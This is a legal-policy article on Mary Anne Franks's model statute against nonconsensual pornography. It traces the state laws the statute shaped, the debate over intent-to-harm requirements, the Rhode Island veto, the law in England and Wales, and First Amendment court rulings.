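# Mary Anne Franks's "Revenge Porn" Reform: A View from the Front Lines (2017) and the Laws It Helped to Shape

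## The first state laws and Franks's model statute, 2013 to 2017

Mary Anne Franks's *"Revenge Porn" Reform* (2017) is a Florida Law Review article about the movement in the United States to criminalize "revenge porn", which means distributing sexually explicit images of a person without that person's consent. Franks was then a law professor at the University of Miami and the legislative and technology policy director of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative (CCRI), an American nonprofit that opposes online abuse. In 2013 she had drafted a model statute for legislators to copy, and many state laws drew on it. The article is a participant's account, since Franks had proposed many of the reforms it describes.

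Franks prefers the term "nonconsensual pornography" because "revenge" implies a motive that many distributors do not have. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative's *Brief of Amicus Curiae Cyber Rights Initiative* (2019), filed in an Illinois case, cites her article for the example of rapists who record their attacks to discourage victims from reporting them. The brief adds sex traffickers who use images to keep people in the trade, and website owners who want money or notoriety. The popular term also suggests that the victim once gave the picture to a lover, but such images also come from hidden cameras, hacked accounts and recordings of assaults. In the Initiative's own 2017 survey of 3,044 adult social media users, nearly 80% of those who admitted distributing such images reported some motive other than hurting the victim. Only about one respondent in twenty admitted to the conduct, so that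 figure is based on about 150 people's descriptions of their own motives.

### What existing law left out

CCRI grew out of a case of this kind, which Franks recounts in *Drafting an Effective "Revenge Porn" Law* (2021), her guide for legislators. Holly Jacobs, who later took that name to escape her search results, was finishing a doctorate in Miami when an anonymous email gave her 22 minutes to reply before "distribution" of her intimate photographs began. Three days later the pictures were on more than 200 websites, and her boss had received them. After a month of takedown notices the pictures were gone, but within two weeks they had reappeared on 300 sites. Lawyers and police officers repeatedly told her that her former boyfriend was breaking no law. Jacobs started the End Revenge Porn campaign, then formed CCRI in 2013 with the activist Charlotte Laws and two law professors, Franks and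 Danielle Citron.

Existing laws often did not cover revenge porn. Most states had harassment statutes, but these generally required a course of conduct. In *Criminalizing Revenge Porn*, Citron and Franks (2014) describe a woman they call "Jane", whose former boyfriend posted her naked photograph with her contact information. Strangers wrote and called, many of them wanting sex. The police told her that a single post was an isolated event, and that her ex had neither threatened her nor asked others to stalk her. Franks (2013) described a similar gap in the federal stalking statute in *Combating Non-Consensual Pornography*, a working paper that contains the first model statute. The federal statute required an intent to injure, harass, intimidate or distress, and a website owner could say with some plausibility that he only wanted traffic.

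Voyeurism laws punished people who took pictures secretly, so they did not help a person who had agreed to the picture, or had taken it herself, and objected only to its publication. In *People v. Barber* (2014), a New York court dismissed every charge against a man who had posted nude photographs of his girlfriend on Twitter and sent them to her sister and her employer. *When Free Speech and Privacy Collide*, a student note in the Cardozo Law Review, explains that the surveillance charge failed because prosecutors had not adequately alleged how he obtained the images. The federal Video Voyeurism Prevention Act of 2004 covered broadcasting an image, but only within the "special maritime and territorial jurisdiction", which is largely federal property and ships.

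Copyright looked more promising because a victim could use it against a website directly. Section 230, the 1996 federal law that generally protects online services from liability for what their users post, does not block copyright claims. But copyright belongs to whoever took the photograph, so a victim whose partner held the camera usually had no claim. A victim who owned the picture had to submit it to a government office to register it. Section 230 generally blocked privacy suits against websites, while suits against the original poster required proof of who that was, money for lawyers and a defendant with assets. They could also bring the images more publicity. Citron and Franks infer that civil remedies failed to deter, since otherwise reports of victimization and revenge porn sites would probably not have been multiplying. The inference is a little weak because reports also rise when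 more people own camera phones or learn where to complain, but the practical obstacles to suing existed either way.

Franks argued in the working paper that the law treated consent to a sexual image as absolute when it should have treated it as contextual. In her view, a person who agrees to let one partner see a photograph has not agreed to let others see it, just as a person who agrees to physical contact in one setting has not agreed to it in every other.

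### From three states to thirty-eight

Before 2013, according to the article's abstract, only three states criminalized the unauthorized disclosure of sexually explicit images of adults. The 2021 guide lists them as New Jersey, Alaska and Texas. In September 2013, Franks counted only New Jersey as having a law that clearly and comprehensively covered the conduct. The count of three also includes laws that a prosecutor could apply to the conduct. New Jersey's statute had been in force since January 2004. Disclosure carried three to five years in prison, and there had been at least two successful prosecutions under the statute.

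Legislators in other states were copying a Florida bill even though it had died in committee in the spring of 2013. Franks thought it was badly drafted, and the working paper was partly an attempt to give them a better model. By March 2014 she had helped to draft more than a dozen bills, according to the University of Miami's *Professor Mary Anne Franks Testifies Before Illinois Judiciary Committee* (2014). Six states had laws when Citron and Franks first published their article, according to Ribot's *Revenge Porn and the First Amendment* (2019). Franks reports that thirty-eight states and Washington, D.C., had them by July 2017. By then, Google, Facebook and Twitter had banned nonconsensual pornography from their platforms, and Merriam-Webster had added "revenge porn" to its dictionary.

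The thirty-eight laws did not all follow the model. CCRI advised drafters in a majority of the states that legislated, but Franks cautions in the guide that the final texts do not necessarily follow its recommendations. She adds that far too many state laws have burdensome requirements, narrow coverage or constitutional defects. The number of laws therefore shows how quickly legislatures accepted that the conduct should be a crime, but it is much weaker evidence that they accepted her definition of it.

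Franks also wanted a federal crime, mainly because of Section 230. The section overrides inconsistent state laws, which shields many websites from state prosecution, but it does not affect federal criminal law. A federal statute could therefore apply to the sites as well as the people who uploaded to them. Franks began working with the office of Congresswoman Jackie Speier in 2013, and her model statute became the template for the Intimate Privacy Protection Act, which Speier introduced with bipartisan support on July 14, 2016. Facebook, Twitter and the constitutional scholar Erwin Chemerinsky backed the bill, but it did not become law in that Congress. Its sponsors reintroduced it twice in altered form, and in 2021 the House passed a version called the SHIELD Act as part of a larger bill on violence against women.

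### The elements of the model statute

The 2021 guide breaks the offense into three elements: disclosing a private, sexually explicit photograph or video, of an identifiable person, without that person's consent. Franks insists that a statute also specify the *mens rea*, the mental state that the prosecution must prove. She takes her terms for it from the Model Penal Code, a template that many states have adopted in whole or part. The code's four mental states, from most to least blameworthy, are purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence.

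The model statute requires that the disclosure be made knowingly. Franks treats purpose and knowledge as nearly the same here, because the requirement is meant to exclude purely accidental disclosures, such as attaching the wrong file to an email. An image counts if it shows a person's "intimate parts" or the person engaged in a sexual act, and the statute defines both.

The person must be identifiable, either from the image itself or from information displayed with it, so the statute does not cover pictures of anonymous bodies. This requirement also avoids a limit in Florida's 2013 bill, which applied only if the poster included personal identifying information such as a name or address. Franks saw no principled reason for that condition. A face is enough to identify someone, especially when the sender mails the picture to that person's relatives or colleagues. The guide specifies no separate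 mental state for this element, though on a natural reading "knowingly" at the start of the sentence applies to it.

The choice of mental state matters most for consent. The 2021 text requires that the distributor knew the person had not consented or recklessly disregarded the risk that she had not. Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustified risk. Suppose a man receives a naked picture of a friend's former girlfriend and forwards it. If he suspects that she never agreed, he is reckless. If the question never occurs to him, he is at most negligent, and the 2021 model does not cover him. A law that required knowledge would also fail to cover a man who suspects and deliberately doesn't ask, or a site owner who accepts anonymous uploads with the same suspicion. A recklessness standard covers both. It still requires that the accused was aware of the risk, and it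 doesn't apply to someone who had a good reason to take it.

Franks would add no further requirement that the distributor meant to harass or distress the person shown.

The model statute has two exceptions. One covers images of voluntary exposure in public or commercial settings, so that a person can photograph and report a flasher, or forward a link to commercial pornography, without committing a crime. The other covers disclosures in the public interest, including the ordinary work of police, courts and doctors. Franks also gives the example of a parent who, without the child's express permission, sends a platform copies of a child's images to have them removed. She calls for a "narrow" public-interest exception, but the model introduces its examples with "including but not limited to", and this open-ended wording would leave much to the judge.

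### Limits on scope

Most of Franks's advice on scope responds to particular bills. A draft Michigan bill covered any sexually explicit "photograph, drawing, or other visual image", so Franks advises legislators in her guide to leave drawings out. Michigan narrowed the category before passing its law. Georgia's H.B. 838 defined nudity to include buttocks or breasts with less than a fully opaque covering, and male genitals in a "discernibly turgid state" even when covered. Franks warns that definitions this wide create a "baby in the bath" problem, in which parents commit a crime by sharing innocent pictures of their children.

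Franks had first raised that problem against Florida's bill in the working paper, where she wrote that a mother who uploaded a picture of her toddler in the bath would violate it. That seems overstated, because the bill also required a purpose of harassing the person shown, which such a mother would lack. The objection is stronger against a statute without a motive clause, which is the kind Franks wanted. Her model statute counts naked genitals as intimate parts and has no exception for family photographs, so the mother would avoid liability only if a court let a parent consent for the child or found another reason to excuse her.

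A law that covers only nudity can also be too narrow. Franks criticized Florida's approach with the example of a man who uploads a picture of his sleeping girlfriend's face after he has ejaculated on it. The image is plainly sexual but may show no nudity. The September 2013 model would not have covered it either, because it defined sexual contact as intercourse. The 2021 text covers such images by counting the transfer of semen onto any part of the body as a sexual act.

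Florida's bill applied only to social networks and other websites, and Georgia's only to electronic transmission or posting. Franks argues against such limits by citing a man who allegedly left explicit DVDs of his former girlfriend on car windshields in her neighborhood, and another who sent glossy prints of his ex-wife by FedEx to her boss and to her home, where her seven-year-old son opened the envelope. Pennsylvania's H.B. 2107 covered only current or former sexual or intimate partners, so it did not apply to friends, co-workers or strangers.

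Franks's last rule is that a state should not give online services more immunity than Section 230 already gives them. She names no bill that breaks this rule. She argues that the section protects a service only to the extent that it acts as an intermediary for other people's content, and that a state can prosecute a site that helps to create or develop the material. She relies on *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, a 2008 decision of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit. In 2013 she had called the same decision an apparent outlier, so a state that took this advice would have been testing how far the immunity extends.

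### How the text changed

The model statute went through several versions. The table compares the September 2013 text in the working paper, a July 2014 text, and the October 2021 text in the guide. The July 2014 text is taken from Bennett and Bennett (2015), the website of a Houston criminal defense firm, which reproduced it to criticize it.

| | September 2013 | July 2014 | October 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
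| Conduct | Disclosing | Knowingly disclosing | Knowingly disclosing or threatening to disclose |
| Mental state as to consent | None stated | Knew or should have known | Knew or recklessly disregarded the risk |
| Identifiable person | Not an element | An element | An element, with the means of identification spelled out |
| Reasonable expectation of privacy | An element | Absent | Optional, in brackets |
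| General public-interest exception | No | Yes | Yes |

An October 2013 version had already added the word "intentionally" before "discloses". Bennett and Bennett accuse Franks of quietly changing the text after insisting that the earlier version was sound, and the changes do move toward what her critics had wanted. The first model specified no mental state, which is hard to reconcile with her later insistence that a statute specify one for each element. In *2015.11 Also, in Mary Anne Franks's Perfect World* (2015), the same firm attacked the 2014 "should have known" wording, arguing that it would criminalize anyone who shared a certain image from a blog post by an American Civil Liberties Union lawyer. The public-interest exception might or might not have protected that person. By 2021 Franks had replaced the negligence standard with recklessness, so the model no longer covered people who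 share an image without any awareness that consent might be missing.

Adding threats widened the offense to cover the email that Holly Jacobs received, as well as the abuser or trafficker who gets what he wants by threatening to publish a picture and never publishes it. In CCRI's 2017 survey, about 8% of respondents said that someone had distributed intimate images of them without consent, and another 4.8% said that someone had threatened to, so a statute that covered only disclosure would leave out a sizable group.

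The phrase "reasonable expectation of privacy" was the least settled part of the model statute. The 2013 version made it an element and explained that a person who lets a partner take or keep an image still has that expectation toward everyone outside the relationship. The phrase was gone by July 2014 and returned in 2021 as optional text in brackets. Franks sees one benefit in it, which is to stress that the law protects only private images, but the exception for voluntary public exposure already does this. She thinks the phrase may create more ambiguity than it resolves because of its "doctrinal baggage" from the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches. Courts applying that amendment have often held that people lose their expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to someone else. Applied to intimate images, this reasoning would leave unprotected a victim who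 sent a picture to one trusted person, which is the case existing law had failed to cover. The bracketed text is meant to prevent this by protecting disclosures within a confidential relationship. It also brings back negligence, since it covers a distributor who "knew or should have known" of the expectation.

### The Illinois statute

Illinois came closest to enacting the model. Its legislators asked Franks for help in 2013, she testified for the bill in early 2014, and it became law that December. Franks calls it the strongest intimate privacy law in the country. The statute punishes anyone who intentionally disseminates an image of another person engaged in a sexual act or with intimate parts exposed, if that person is identifiable from the image or from information displayed with it. It has no motive requirement. Its exceptions cover voluntary exposure in public or commercial settings,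 lawful criminal investigations, the reporting of unlawful conduct, and dissemination that "serves a lawful public purpose".

The Illinois law differs from the 2021 model on consent. It requires only that the distributor "knows or should have known" that the person had not consented. This negligence standard matches the July 2014 text and is easier for prosecutors to meet than recklessness. The guide's advice that the mental state be "no higher than recklessness" allows a negligence standard, but its explanation that an offender must actually have known of a substantial risk would rule it out.

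Illinois also made privacy part of the offense, which the 2014 model had dropped and the 2021 model leaves optional. The distributor must have obtained the image in circumstances in which a reasonable person would understand that it "was to remain private". This wording avoids the Fourth Amendment phrase and gives the accused a defense that the 2014 model did not explicitly offer. In February 2018 a court sentenced an Effingham man to 30 months in prison under the statute, after he pleaded guilty to sending a sex video of a former partner to a website and sending links to her family and friends. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld the law the following year, with its negligence standard for consent intact.

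## The dispute over requiring intent to harass

Illinois left out the motive requirement that most other states put into their laws. Such a requirement makes disclosure a crime only if the distributor acted in order to harass, humiliate or distress the person shown. Alabama's version, which appears in C.A. Goldberg's *States with Revenge Porn Laws*, requires "intent to harass, threaten, coerce, or intimidate". Utah and Wisconsin were the first states to pass laws based on Franks's draft. The Daily Dot reported in 2014 that Utah, but not Wisconsin, had added a motive requirement.

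VICE counted 34 states with laws on nonconsensual pornography by mid-2016, 23 of which required intent to harm. Eaton and McGlynn's 2020 review of the psychology and law of the subject put the share at just over half. When 48 states had laws, an article carried by USA Country News reported, without giving a number, that most required proof of intent to harm. A majority of states probably still have the requirement. The exact count depends on how one classifies laws such as Rhode Island's, which accepts recklessness about harm rather than requiring a purpose to cause it.

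### Franks's case against the requirement

Franks objects to the clause mainly because she regards nonconsensual pornography as an invasion of privacy, which happens regardless of how the distributor felt about the person in the picture. In 2013 the Florida branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) said it would worry less about a law limited to people who meant to harass or do harm. Franks answered that the victim suffers the same whatever the intent, according to WGCU (2013), a Florida public broadcaster.

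She also compares intimate images with medical records, financial data and phone usage records, whose unauthorized disclosure state and federal laws punish without requiring any intent to harass. Simple Justice's *Am Open Letter to ACLU's Lee Rowland* (2015), a post on a legal blog, quotes this argument to ridicule it. The comparison is fair up to a point, but those laws mostly bind hospitals, banks, phone companies and their staff, who have taken on a duty of confidentiality, while an image law binds everyone who receives a picture. Motive also matters in federal health privacy law, where knowing disclosure is a crime in itself but an intent to profit or to cause malicious harm raises the maximum sentence from one year to ten.

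Franks also argues that these clauses confuse *mens rea* with motive. In her view, the mental state that matters is whether the distributor meant to disclose the image and what he knew about consent. His reason for disclosing it is motive, which is not an element of most crimes. She is right about most crimes, but the distinction is less firm than she suggests. Burglary, for example, requires entering a building with the intent to commit a crime inside, and courts treat that further purpose as part of the *mens rea*. A legislature that adds "with intent to harass" may be deliberately defining a narrower crime.

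Franks's most practical argument is that requiring intent to harass excuses distributors who have no wish to distress their victims. Owners of revenge porn sites have no grievance against the thousands of strangers they display. One of them, she notes, said of his site, "We don't want anyone shamed or hurt", and described it as entertainment and business. Other distributors assume that the victim will never find out, so they can hardly be acting to distress her. Her examples include fraternity members who uploaded photographs of unconscious, naked women to a members-only Facebook page, and caretakers who posted explicit images of their patients on Snapchat.

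The requirement of intent to harass is only one obstacle to prosecuting site owners, because Section 230 already shields many of them from state prosecution. Federal prosecutors charged Hunter Moore, who ran the site Is Anyone Up, for paying a hacker to steal photographs, not for publishing them. The argument against the requirement is stronger in the case of individuals who share pictures for fun.

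Franks told VICE that many prosecutors think intent to harm is almost impossible to prove, even when it exists, because motives are so mixed. Lee Rowland, an ACLU staff attorney, replied that a reasonable jury would convict someone who posted another person's nude photographs. Neither could cite research on how intent clauses work in practice. The sponsor of Arizona's 2016 law, which includes such a clause, recalled that he advised a woman to have a lawyer warn her former boyfriend that the law was coming, and that the man never carried out his threat to post her pictures.

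Franks also says that a motive requirement makes the new laws duplicate harassment statutes, which exist in every state and have proved inadequate. This seems overstated. The police turned away "Jane", the woman in Citron and Franks's article, because a single post was not a course of conduct. An image law with a motive clause would still have covered a single post by a vindictive former boyfriend.

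### The highway patrol officers

One of Franks's examples shows how much the outcome of a case can depend on a law's wording. Officers of the California Highway Patrol searched the phones of women they had arrested for drunk driving, found intimate pictures and forwarded them to one another in what one officer called a "game". The table shows how three texts that Franks cites would apply to those facts if each had been in force in California.

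| | Utah H.B. 71 (2014) | Pennsylvania H.B. 2107 | Illinois (2014) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate distribution | Met | Met | Met |
| Relationship to the person shown | None required | Not met: must be a current or former partner | None required |
| Purpose | Probably not met: intent to cause emotional distress or harm | Probably not met: intent to harass, annoy or alarm | None required |
| Identifiable person | Not in the quoted text | Not in the quoted text | Depends on the picture |

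Under Utah's law, an officer could say he wanted to amuse his colleagues and assumed the woman would never know. A prosecutor could easily show contempt for her, but contempt does not establish that he meant to cause her distress. Pennsylvania's bill would fail for the same reason, and also because it requires a relationship that the officer and the woman did not have. The Illinois law fits much better, since the officers obtained the pictures in plainly private circumstances, knew that nobody had agreed to their circulation and were not conducting a lawful investigation.

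A prosecution in Illinois could still fail over whether the woman was identifiable. The law might not apply if a picture showed only her body and the officers passed on her name in conversation instead of displaying it with the image. Computer crime laws could cover the officer who searched the phone, but they would be less useful against a colleague who only received the picture and sent it on.

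### Whether the clause helps a law survive in court

Supporters of motive requirements often present them as a way to satisfy the First Amendment. Franks replies that the Supreme Court has never required them in laws regulating expression, and that they can create constitutional problems themselves. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative's *Minnesota v. Casillas* (2021), a brief in a state case, repeats both claims, and Foley's *But, I Didn't Mean to Hurt You* (2021) argues that the First Amendment does not require motive requirements. The 2019 Illinois decision is good authority for that view, but Franks's evidence that these requirements do harm is weaker.

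Franks relies first on *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992). The city had charged a teenager with burning a cross in a Black family's yard, under an ordinance against symbols likely to arouse "anger, alarm or resentment" on the basis of race, religion or gender. The Supreme Court struck the ordinance down because it singled out hostile messages on chosen subjects, even within a category of speech that the city could ban. By analogy, a law that punishes people for disclosing intimate images out of hostility, but permits them to do so for profit or amusement, might also discriminate by viewpoint.

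This extends the case considerably, since the St. Paul ordinance had no motive requirement. Later decisions also support the opposite view. In *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993) the Court upheld longer sentences for offenders who choose their victims by race. In *Virginia v. Black* (2003) it held that a state may ban cross burning done with intent to intimidate, and the intent was part of what made the ban permissible.

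Franks also cites rulings against cyberbullying laws in New York and North Carolina. In 2014, New York's highest court struck down an Albany County law that covered electronic communications meant to "harass, annoy, threaten" or humiliate, among other purposes. In 2016, North Carolina's Supreme Court struck down a ban on posting private, personal or sexual information about a minor with intent to intimidate or torment. Franks says the courts found such words unconstitutionally vague.

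The breadth of both laws mattered at least as much. Almost any fact about a child could count as "personal" information, and the Albany law applied to communications about adults as well as children. The rulings show that an intent clause will not save a broadly drafted law, but not that adding one would weaken a narrow law on intimate images. An extra element can only reduce what a law punishes, so it cannot make the law more overbroad, though a loose word such as "annoy" could make it vaguer.

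### What distributors report about their motives

Franks's practical argument depends on how many distributors act without malice. Her main evidence is the Initiative's survey, which *2017 Nationwide Online Study of Nonconsensual Porn Victimization and Perpetration* (Eaton, Jacobs and Ruvalcaba, 2017) describes in detail. Of the 3,044 respondents, 159 admitted sharing an image without consent. Of those 159, 126 chose the answer that they were just sharing with friends and didn't intend to hurt the person, and about 12% said they were upset with the victim or wanted to do harm. Six wanted likes or comments online, and nobody chose money as a reason.

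The wording of the most popular answer is a problem because people who had shared a picture with friends could not choose it without also claiming to have meant no harm. People who did mean harm also have a reason not to admit it, even anonymously. The researchers recruited participants through Facebook advertisements and caution that the sample does not represent the country. Such a survey would be unlikely to reach the few people who run revenge porn sites, which may explain why nobody mentioned money.

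Other research has similar findings. According to a summary by the National Criminal Justice Association, Iman Said and Rachel McNealey surveyed 713 college students and found that those who shared images mostly showed them to friends, as a joke or to gossip about the person pictured. They seldom acted out of revenge and usually did not post the images online, and the person pictured was often not a current or former partner. Much of this conduct would fall outside existing criminal laws.

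Studies of websites have found a different mix of motives. Eaton and McGlynn describe research on 77 high-volume sites where the motives were sexual gratification and proving masculinity to other men, and a study of MyEx.com where men justified their posts as revenge for infidelity or other wrongs. Culture Reframed's *Identifying Drivers of Nonconsensual Intimate Image Sharing* summarizes a 2025 synthesis by Nygård and colleagues, which found that the conduct is mainly a form of bonding among boys and men, though bullying, social control and revenge also play a part. The share of malicious distributors therefore varies with the source of the data, but studies using several methods have found that many distributors are not seeking revenge.

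That finding supports Franks's claim that a motive requirement excludes much of the conduct. It also supports the other side, because removing the requirement would make criminals of many people who resemble neither a vengeful ex-boyfriend nor a website owner. In the 2017 survey, 71 of the 159 had shared by text message and 38 in person, compared with 17 who used a website.

The survey contains some evidence that a broader law would deter such people. Seventy-one said they might have stopped if they had known sharing was a minor crime in their state, and 88 if they had known they could go to prison. These answers are guesses about past behavior by people who had just been asked to explain it.

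### The ACLU's case and the Rhode Island veto

Rowland told the Daily Dot that she wanted laws to target "truly malicious invaders of privacy". She thought that a law against merely sharing an image had no chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge. When Speier introduced her federal bill in 2016, Rowland said it should require prosecutors to prove that the accused intended to harm the victim and knew the victim had not consented, and that the victim expected the image to stay private.

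Rowland gave the example of a woman whose date sends her an unwanted nude picture of himself. The woman feels harassed and forwards it to a friend for advice, which Rowland said would be a crime under the bill. Franks conceded to VICE that prosecutors could in theory charge the woman, but said they never would, since it was hard enough to get them to take cases of stalking and sexual assault. Rowland answered that courts don't uphold a law just because prosecutors are expected to use it with restraint. Rowland's argument is the stronger one here, and her example is plausible, since Said and McNealey found that receiving unsolicited explicit images was among the strongest predictors of sharing images without consent.

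The same dispute determined whether a Rhode Island bill became law that year. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Criminal Offenses* (2016) would have punished anyone who intentionally disseminated a sexual image without the depicted person's "affirmative consent" and "for no legitimate purpose", if a reasonable person would have understood that the image was to remain private. A first offense would have carried up to a year in prison. The bill had five exemptions, including one for matters of public concern, but no motive requirement. The House passed it 68 to 1, and the Senate passed it unanimously.

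Governor Gina Raimondo vetoed Rhode Island's revenge porn bill on June 20, 2016, her first veto in 18 months in office. She objected that the bill could cover works of art and that it lacked safeguards found in "virtually all other similar state statutes", such as a requirement of intent to harass, according to her veto message, quoted in *Rhode Island governor vetoes revenge porn bill* (2016). "Virtually all" was too strong, because 11 of the 34 existing laws had no such requirement by VICE's count. She said she would sign "a more carefully worded law", according to the American Booksellers Association's *Rhode Island Governor Vetoes "Revenge Porn" Bill as Threat to Free Speech*.

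Her objections followed a letter from the ACLU of Rhode Island (2016) and two press groups. They feared the bill could make it a crime to publish news photographs such as those of naked prisoners at Abu Ghraib, the American-run prison in Iraq. The public-interest exemption did not reassure them, because a publisher would have to predict whether a jury would agree that a picture served the public. The groups were also concerned about people who forward images already in circulation. They wrote that the bill would make a criminal of any teenager who found and shared the nude photographs of the actress Jennifer Lawrence and other celebrities that hackers had stolen in 2014.

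Under the bill, a third party who received an image committed no crime without "actual knowledge" that someone had disseminated it unlawfully. This rule would protect someone who mistook a leaked picture for commercial pornography. It would do little to protect someone who shared the Lawrence photographs after reading in the news that they were stolen, so the ACLU's example holds.

Franks uses the same theft to argue for her side. She says a motive requirement would wrongly excuse people such as the distributors of the celebrity pictures, who had no personal quarrel with the women. The ACLU considers passing on a famous stolen picture without ill will too minor for the criminal law, while Franks sees it as knowingly exposing someone's body to more strangers. Eaton and McGlynn support her on the harm, citing research in which victims describe each new viewing as a further abuse. This research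 doesn't settle whether forwarding a picture that millions have already seen deserves a prison term.

Rhode Island Attorney General Peter Kilmartin, whose office had drafted the bill, called the demand for a motive requirement a "red herring" in his *Attorney General Peter F. Kilmartin Statement on the Veto of H7537/S2540*. He repeated Franks's arguments about people who act for profit and about other privacy laws, and pointed out that Rhode Island's identity theft law punishes unauthorized disclosure even without intent to defraud.

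### Standards that refer to harm without requiring malice

In a footnote to her guide, Franks offers a fallback for legislators who must include some reference to harm. The law could apply when a reasonable person would know that the disclosure would cause harm or distress, whatever the distributor's purpose. This standard would almost certainly cover the highway patrol officers, but it would also cover nearly everyone who shares a private sexual image without consent, so Franks concedes little to the ACLU by offering it. It is also a negligence standard, which fits poorly with her preference for recklessness on the question of consent.

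In Rhode Island, Raimondo proposed her own bill in 2018 that required intent to harm, and Kilmartin proposed one that did not. The ACLU of Rhode Island's *Testimony on 18-H 7718, and in Opposition to 18-H 7452* (2018) supported Raimondo's bill, asserting without data that such requirements "have worked well" elsewhere. Raimondo and Kilmartin agreed on a compromise between the two bills, and the legislature passed it that April with the governor's support, the Associated Press (2018) reported.

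Under the statute, reproduced in WomensLaw's *11-64-3. Unauthorized dissemination of indecent material*, the distributor need only have known that the person depicted was likely to suffer harm, or recklessly disregarded that likelihood. A site owner who wants only money can meet this test, but someone who truly never thinks about harm does not, although a jury may not believe him. The ACLU of Rhode Island (2018) asked Raimondo to veto this bill too, because it still did not require intent to harm, and Brown (2025) called for the same requirement in a later bill on AI-made images.

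### England and Wales

England and Wales have tried both approaches. The Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015 made it an offense to disclose a private sexual photograph or film without consent and with intent to cause distress. A court could not find this intent merely because distress was a natural and probable result, so prosecutors needed further evidence of intent. Eaton and McGlynn cite research, led by McGlynn, which found that the British requirement hindered prosecutions. McGlynn favors reform, but the finding is consistent with the wording of the Act.

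The Online Safety Act 2023 replaced this offense at the end of January 2024. Sharing an intimate image without consent is now a crime whatever the motive, unless the sharer reasonably believed that the person consented. The basic offense carries up to six months in prison. Sharing with intent to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or for sexual gratification, is a more serious offense with a maximum of two years. The highway patrol officers would probably have been guilty of the basic 2024 offense but not the 2015 one.

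Parliament dealt with sympathetic cases through exceptions. One covers pictures of children of a kind that families ordinarily share, which answers the "baby in the bath" problem. The woman with the unwanted picture in Rowland's example could use the defense of reasonable excuse, but she would have to prove it. The ACLU had objected to a similar burden on publishers in Rhode Island.

Comparing prosecution totals before and after 2024 would not isolate the effect of dropping the intent requirement, because the new law also covers more kinds of image, including fabricated ones, and gives victims the anonymity that complainants in sexual offense cases receive. Because the basic offense was a minor one, only magistrates could try it, and prosecutors ordinarily had six months from the sharing to bring a charge. A victim whose pictures circulated in secret, as the arrested women's did, might not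 learn of it in time.

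## The First Amendment objections and what the courts decided

The ACLU's demand for a motive requirement was part of a broader argument that laws on nonconsensual pornography punish speech because of what it shows. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a law is content-based if it applies to speech because of its topic or message. A law that punishes people for sharing a naked picture, but not an embarrassing clothed one, looks content-based. Content-based laws are presumptively invalid and must pass strict scrutiny. They must serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it, so the state can't use one if a less restrictive measure would work as well.

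States have more freedom to punish a few historic categories of speech, such as obscenity, child pornography and true threats. None of these clearly covers a private photograph of a naked adult, and the Court has been unwilling to add to them. Between 2010 and 2012 it refused to add depictions of animal cruelty, violent video games sold to children, and lies about military medals.

The objection about news, art and history came to court first. In September 2014 the ACLU sued Arizona in *Antigone Books v. Horne* on behalf of booksellers, publishers, librarians and press photographers. Arizona had made it a felony to disclose a picture of a nude person if the distributor knew or should have known that the person had not consented. The law applied even if the person was not identifiable and had not expected privacy, and it had no exception for news. One of the ACLU's examples was "Napalm Girl",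 the 1972 photograph of a naked Vietnamese child running from an attack. Arizona exempted voluntary exposure in public, but the child had not chosen to be naked. Arizona was unlikely to prosecute a history teacher for showing the picture, but a bookseller who stocked it would have had to rely on prosecutors not to bring charges.

Arizona agreed to suspend enforcement that November. In July 2015 it settled, and a federal court permanently barred prosecutors from enforcing the law without ruling on whether it was constitutional. Arizona's 2016 replacement requires an identifiable person, a reasonable expectation of privacy and an intent to harm or harass. The settlement was a practical victory for the ACLU but is weak evidence against Franks's model statute, which by July 2014 already had an identifiability element and a public-interest exception.

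### Franks's replies

Franks's comparison with medical and financial records also answers the First Amendment objection. The laws that protect those records restrict speech by its content too, since a nurse may discuss the weather with anyone but not a patient's diagnosis, and few people think these laws unconstitutional. Franks does see a difference in demand. She writes that as many as 10,000 websites feature revenge porn, while there are not thousands of sites devoted to other people's medical records or credit card numbers. The Illinois Supreme Court quotes this passage from her 2017 article in *The People of the State of Illinois v. Bethany Austin* (Neville, 2019), its ruling on the state's law.

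Her article also argues that the First Amendment does not protect the unauthorized distribution of intimate images "unrelated to any public interest". Supreme Court precedent gives this some support. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), which protected a church's pickets near a soldier's funeral, the Court said that speech on purely private matters often receives less rigorous protection. The Court has several times ruled for news organizations that published private facts, including rape victims' names, but it relied on the public importance of the information. It has never decided whether a state may punish someone for truthfully disclosing a purely private matter.

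Exposure also silences people. Victims may withdraw from online life entirely, as the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative notes in its guide for legislators, and others may never send an intimate picture for fear that it will be shared. The Supreme Court recognized a similar interest in *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), accepting that people talk more freely when their phone calls are protected. But it ruled for a radio host who had broadcast an illegally recorded call, because the call was about a public labor dispute and he had no part in recording it.

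Franks answers the overbreadth objection by pointing to narrow definitions and to the model statute's exceptions for public exposure and the public interest. She adds that people can still share sexual images with consent and "criticize or complain about fellow citizens" without violating their privacy. A public-interest exception would almost certainly protect the Vietnam photograph, but its protection is less certain in harder cases, as the press groups objected in Rhode Island.

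Prosecutors in several states made a simpler argument, that the images are obscene and therefore unprotected. Franks's explanation of the harm does little to support it. She writes that distributing such images "is not wrong because nudity is shameful" but because exposing a person's body against her will deprives her of privacy. Under obscenity law, a work is obscene if it appeals to prurient interest, is patently offensive and lacks serious value. The result would usually be the same whether or not the person in a photograph had agreed to its release.

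### The first rulings in Texas and Vermont

The highest courts of five states ruled on these laws between 2018 and 2022, and all five upheld them. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative filed supporting briefs in at least four of the cases. The laws differed on the points that matter most to Franks's argument.

| Final ruling | Intent to harm | Mental state as to consent | Scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
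| *State v. VanBuren* (Vermont, 2018) | Required, unless the aim was profit | Knowledge | Strict |
| *People v. Austin* (Illinois, 2019) | Not required | Knew or should have known | Intermediate |
| *State v. Casillas* (Minnesota, 2020) | Not required for the basic offense | Knew or should have known | Strict |
| *Ex parte Jones* (Texas, 2021) | Not required | Knowledge or recklessness, read in by the court | Strict |
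| *State v. Katz* (Indiana, 2022) | Not required | Knew or should have known | Strict |

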